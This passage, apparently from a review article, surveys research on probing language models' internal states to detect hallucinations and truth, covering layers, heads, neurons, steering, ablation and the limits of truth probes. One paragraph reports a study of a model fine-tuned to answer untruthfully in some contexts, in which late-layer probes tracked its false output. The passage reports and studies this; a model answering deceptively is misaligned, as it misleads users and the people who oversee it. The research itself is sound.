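| 9–12 | 0.754 | 0.683 |
| 13–16 | 0.812 | 0.782 |
| 17–20 | 0.808 | 0.782 |
| 21–24 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 25–28 | 0.660 | 0.744 |
| 29–32 | 0.664 | 0.714 |
| All 32 | **0.853** | **0.820** |

For attention ratios, layers 13 to 20 are the most useful, but no group of layers matches the full set. Hidden-state probes on layers 24 and 28 scored 0.813 and 0.836 when transferred from answers to summaries, about 0.17 more than attention ratios from the same part of the network. This may be because the hidden state after layer 28 can still contain what layers 13 to 20 added, while the attention weights in layer 28 show only where that layer attends. The hidden-state probes also had 4,096 inputs instead of 128, so the comparison isn't exact.

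Hidden-state probes tend to do best near the middle as well. Rathmayr and colleagues found the best layer just past the midpoint for all four of their observer models, and using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. They searched only the upper half of each network, and for Llama 3.1 8B the best layer was the earliest they tried, so an earlier layer might have done better.

Lee and colleagues got their best results from layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The neighbouring layers were nearly as good. On TruthfulQA with the Qwen model, cross-validation selected layers 17 to 21, all with AUROCs above 0.93.

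Probes can still read the signal in much later layers. O'Neill and colleagues found that a probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an F1 of 0.98 on news summaries by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 until layer 37 of 42. Obeso and colleagues probed a layer 95% of the way through the network and still detected invented names and dates well. A high score at a layer therefore shows that the information is present there, but not that the layer produced it.

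Probes on late layers may do worse because those layers prepare the next token, which isn't always the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with a model fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in some contexts. The researchers trained probes on contexts where the model answered truthfully, then tested them on contexts where it did not. Middle-layer probes usually identified the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. In the training contexts, the correct answer and the output were the same, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either one.

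### Which heads and neurons

Chuang and colleagues also retrained the detector on only the heads with the largest absolute weights in the full Lookback Lens. With 100 heads, the AUROC was 0.828 when the detector was trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 0.811 in the other direction, only 0.025 and 0.009 below the full detector. These 100 heads also did better than any group of 128 heads from four neighbouring layers, so combining heads from different depths seems to help. With ten heads, the AUROC fell slightly from summaries to answers, to 0.792, but much further from answers to summaries, to 0.712.

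Heads with positive weights were not enough alone. For these heads, more attention to the prompt suggests supported text. The 100 most positive heads scored 0.754 and 0.744, and the 100 most negative scored 0.744 and 0.730. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads ground the response in the document, while the negative heads keep the response self-consistent.

The negative weights could have a simpler statistical explanation. As in the earlier two-number example, a classifier can use some inputs to subtract variation they share with others, such as the effect of position in the response. Heads used this way would get negative weights even if they did nothing for consistency. The researchers also did not report results for a detector trained on 100 random heads, which might have done nearly as well as the one trained on the selected heads.

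Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison for hidden states, whose individual numbers they call neurons. Using a penalty that sets most weights to zero, they selected 200 neurons, about 5% of the total, and report that a probe on these reaches 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC. That percentage includes the 0.5 AUROC that a random detector would get. If the full probe's AUROC is the study's average of 0.952, the 200 neurons score about 0.936, which is 96% of the full probe's margin over chance. A probe on 100 random neurons scored 0.840, or 75% of that margin.

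The selection was also unstable. Only four of the 20 highest-ranked neurons were the same across training folds. Many neurons seem to carry overlapping information, so a slightly different sample of responses changes which neurons are selected.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues found even more overlap in *Readable but Not Controllable* (July 2026), which tested three medical language models and Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of medical questions. Each layer of these models has 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, defined in the study as units inside the feedforward network. Neurons selected for separating errors from correct answers beat random ones only in groups smaller than about 50, and random groups had caught up by about 300. The highest-ranked neurons also changed between token positions, with at most about three of the top 50 in common, although the overall pattern of activity stayed similar.

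Random groups of 500 neurons scored higher than the whole layer of 14,336 (0.807 compared with 0.769 for BioMistral 7B). A subset can't contain more information than the full set, so the whole-layer probe must have used its information less effectively, probably by memorising its training data. Here the probes' scores measured how easily the information could be extracted, rather than whether it was present.

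Some of the overlap may have little to do with errors. Vankadaru and colleagues appear to have pooled their four datasets, whose error rates differ widely. Meditron 7B was wrong on 74% of the questions in one exam dataset and 5% in an automatically generated one. Based on the published counts, a detector that used only the identity of the dataset would get an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron, close to the probe's 0.796. For the other models, it would get 0.76, 0.72 and 0.67, compared with probe scores of 0.767, 0.808 and 0.863. One could identify the dataset from nearly any large group of neurons, since the questions differ in format and subject.

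When trained and tested on the same exam dataset, Meditron's probes scored only 0.61 and 0.58 on the two datasets, while Llama's scored 0.86 and 0.79. Llama's hidden activity therefore contains information about its errors on these questions. Repeating the comparison of random and selected neurons within a single dataset would show whether that information is also spread widely across its neurons.

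### Token positions

Rathmayr and colleagues compared four ways of reading an observer's hidden states, using cross-validation on 5,000 RAGTruth responses. For each single position, they used the layer that performed best.

| Hidden state used | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response, best layer | **0.733** | **0.778** | **0.803** | **0.785** |
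| Average over the response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last token of the response | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging beat both single positions in every layer they tried. This makes sense if the signal of an error is strongest near the unsupported words, which could be anywhere in a long response. But averaging also smooths out token-to-token differences unrelated to errors, which makes a classifier easier to fit and could explain part of the gain. They did not test the response's very last token, which worked well for O'Neill and colleagues on single sentences and for Lee and colleagues on short answers.

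The near-chance result for the prompt's last token is surprising. The observer has not yet processed the response at that point, but the prompt reveals the task. With the error rates of the RAGTruth test set, a probe that recognised only the task would score about 0.7. Either the 5,000 responses came mostly from one task or the probe failed to learn an easy distinction.

The prompt can be much more informative when the model being probed is the one that will write the answer. Vankadaru and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 from the last prompt token, though recognising the dataset could account for much of this in three of the four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.843, well above the 0.67 achievable by recognising the dataset alone. Some of Llama's errors therefore seem predictable before it writes anything.

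### Reading a signal and finding its source

O'Neill and colleagues located the layers where the signal is readable and also tried to find which parts of the network produced it. In their abstract, they place its source in "late-layer MLP activity" (MLP is another name for the feedforward network). The plateau that begins in the middle layers shows where the signal can be read rather than what produces it, so the two results need not conflict.

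Because each layer adds to the hidden state, a linear probe's weighted sum can be split into contributions from each layer. Suppose the sum at layer 10 is 1.2. Layer 7 might have contributed 0.4, layer 8 1.5, and layer 9 −0.7. If later layers don't change that part of the hidden state, probes on layers 11, 20 and 30 can all detect the result, even though layers 7 to 9 produced it.

The method, gradient-times-activation, estimates these contributions while also allowing for changes that later layers make. It multiplies a component's output by the gradient, which measures how much the probe's score would change if the hidden state moved slightly in each direction:

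contribution = gradient · output.

For a probe on layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, the feedforward networks in layers 7 and 8 raised the error score, with layer 8 raising it most, and the one in layer 9 lowered it strongly. Layers outside 7 to 9 contributed very little. The same pattern appeared in CNN/DM, XSum and ContraTales. Layers 7 to 9 are late among the layers that can affect the probe, since nothing after layer 10 can change a hidden state at layer 10, but they are early in the 42-layer network.

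The analysis used the 100 examples with the highest error scores in each dataset and did not compare them with correct sentences. Layer 8 might raise the score by a similar amount for correct sentences too, in which case it would look important without helping to tell errors from correct text.

The contributions of attention heads varied around zero, and different heads ranked highest in different datasets. Attention could still be necessary. A feedforward network processes each token separately, so attention must bring in information from the source before the network can detect a conflict with it. Different heads may do this in different examples, in which case averaging would hide their contributions. These contributions also measure how much each head adds to one probe's score, whereas Lookback Lens uses where the heads attend. Chuang and colleagues had separately trained probes on the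 outputs of the attention steps and found little difference from probes on full hidden states.

### Changing the hidden state

To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction *u*, and removal subtracts the part of the state that lies along it. If *u* has length 1, these are

steered state = h + αu

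state after removal = h − (h · u)u.

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removal gives (0, 4).

O'Neill and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B while it summarised CNN/DM articles. They took a direction from a probe on layer 10 of the same model and added it once, at the start of each summary. GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries at each steering strength α and found unsupported content in 86% of them at α = 60 and 35% at α = −60. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the model uses the direction as a measure of contextual hallucination.

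But the steering also changed how often the summaries repeated phrases. The repetition rate was below 5% at α = 60 and 84% at α = −60. A summary that repeats itself has fewer chances to invent details, so the fall in errors may not mean that the model became more faithful to the article. This explanation is supported by another experiment in the paper, which ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text. The lowest error scores consistently went to repetitive passages, while the passages with the highest scores had no clear pattern. The direction affects what the model writes, but it may represent the difference between new and repeated content. A useful control would compare it with random directions that cause the same amount of repetition.

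Vankadaru and colleagues compared steering with random controls and found no reliable benefit. They tried three targets: the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the strongest overall pattern of variation, and the difference between the averages for errors and correct answers. On held-out questions, steering selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not reliably change accuracy, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls.

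These results contradict O'Neill and colleagues less than they seem to. The summariser's input contained the facts, so steering could make it rely on them more or less. A model answering a medical question from memory may lack the fact it needs, and changing an error signal can't supply it. Vankadaru and colleagues also had little chance of finding an effect in some tests. Llama made only 89 errors in total on the automatically generated questions, and a fifth of the data was held out for steering. If the researchers chose the neurons from pooled data, some neurons may have tracked which dataset a question came from instead of whether the answer was wrong.

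The kind of question may also help explain why Lee and colleagues found a small steering effect on TruthfulQA. Its questions invite common misconceptions, so the model may often have had both the true and the false answer available, which could make steering easier than on a medical exam.

Removing a direction is a more direct test of whether an answer depends on it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (June 2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether a persona changes only a model's output or also what it represents as true. Ghosh (November 2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, examined whether that representation causes the answer. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time true,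 compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes on their hidden states also shifted towards "true".

Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. It should have eliminated most of the effect if the model based its answers on those directions. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods the model calls true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in the effect would still leave the share at about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but the direction it found caused only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

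Ghosh is fairly confident in the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing one direction would do little if the model had copies of the same information elsewhere, which is plausible given how much neurons overlap in the other studies. The experiment therefore shows that the answers did not depend much on those particular directions, but the models may still have used information about truth. The experiment also used deliberate role-play, and ordinary errors may arise differently.

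### Truth or something that goes with it

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised the more basic objection that probes may learn something that goes along with truth in their training data but is not truth. A probe could do well by finding sentences that are commonly believed, that resemble Wikipedia, or that are true and contain no negation. Ruling out every such alternative is difficult because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they can label with confidence. This excludes many debatable claims, so training does little to make the probe distinguish what is true from what textbooks usually assert.

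They tested the objection on LLaMA 30B by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA. It worked well on the original kinds of statement, with accuracy of 72.2% to 97.3% according to *Representation in large language models*. They then negated some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes trained without any negated statements did worse than chance on these negations. Even after 550 labelled negations on one topic and the positive versions of the test statements were added to the training data, the probes did poorly on negations from another topic.

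A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so a score below chance is a clue to what went wrong. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a 2024 explanation that the direction learned from affirmative statements has a component that depends on whether the sentence is negated. For example, the first number in a hidden state could be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while the second number could match the first for affirmative statements and have the opposite sign for negated ones.

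| Statement | Hidden state | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

Both sets of weights classify affirmative statements perfectly, so training on these statements does not favor the second set, even though the first gets every negated statement wrong. Information about truth is easy to read linearly, but the training data were not enough to identify the right direction.

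Bao and colleagues argue that the language model matters more than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Linear and nonlinear probes performed about equally well on most of these models. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that a simple probe can find truth when a model represents it consistently.

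The evidence for a trend is reasonable, but "success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe at 0.55 would count despite being of little use as a detector. The original test may also have used unfavourable layers. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last layer and two others within eight layers of it, while Bao and colleagues chose layers near the middle, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. Bao and colleagues did not test LLaMA 30B, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the layer.

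Bao and colleagues also tested probes on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". With Llama 3.1 8B, all the probes did better than chance on every topic, though "or" was harder on three of them. The training data included negated statements, which should have helped to separate truth from sentence form. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2024, in which training on more than 40 varied datasets made probes carry over better to new tasks. In the paper's own experiments, however, truth probes were more fragile than earlier researchers had assumed when it took more steps to decide whether a statement was true.

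Other correlates can survive a negation test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes earlier probes whose truthfulness scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. *Representation in large language models* accepts the concern but treats it as the problem of telling a representation from a useful shortcut, which is not specific to truth. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing probes on data where the shortcut no longer works.

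The objection weakens claims about what a model believes more than it weakens a detector's reported performance. A probe that tracks whether a claim is commonly believed may still catch many errors in answers to everyday questions. But it would fail on popular misconceptions, and a high AUROC on the original test data would not reveal this. A user would need to know about this limitation before relying on the probe.

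### What an observer can detect

A probe on an observer model can detect an error without showing what the model that made it believed. Rathmayr and colleagues scored GPT-4's responses with a probe on Qwen2.5 14B, without using GPT-4's hidden states. The probe's success shows that Qwen's hidden states, after it has processed the document and response, contain information that helps distinguish supported from unsupported text. It can't show that GPT-4 had internal information about its own error.

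When a response contains a contextual hallucination, another model that reads the response and the source document can represent the mismatch between them, whether or not the model that wrote the response did. The original model may also represent the mismatch only when a researcher runs the finished response back through it, because its hidden states then depend on that text as well as on whatever information led to the error. Using the original model's own hidden states therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects that model's knowledge.

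An observer's signal might also reflect something simpler than a mismatch, such as how predictable the text is. O'Neill and colleagues' probe gave its lowest error scores to repeated text, which is easy to predict. Adding the observer's own token probabilities to the comparison would show whether the hidden states contribute information beyond predictability.

Probing a model before it answers is a better way to separate the two kinds of information, because a probe that predicts an error from the prompt alone cannot be using the wording of the answer. Llama's score of 0.843 on medical questions is evidence of this kind, even after allowing for differences between the datasets. The score could still reflect the general difficulty of the questions, which another model's hidden states might reveal just as well. Training probes on both models' states for the same prompts, with labels from one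 model's answers, would test this. If that model's states predicted its errors better than the other model's states did, particularly on questions the other model answers correctly, they would contain information specific to that model's knowledge.
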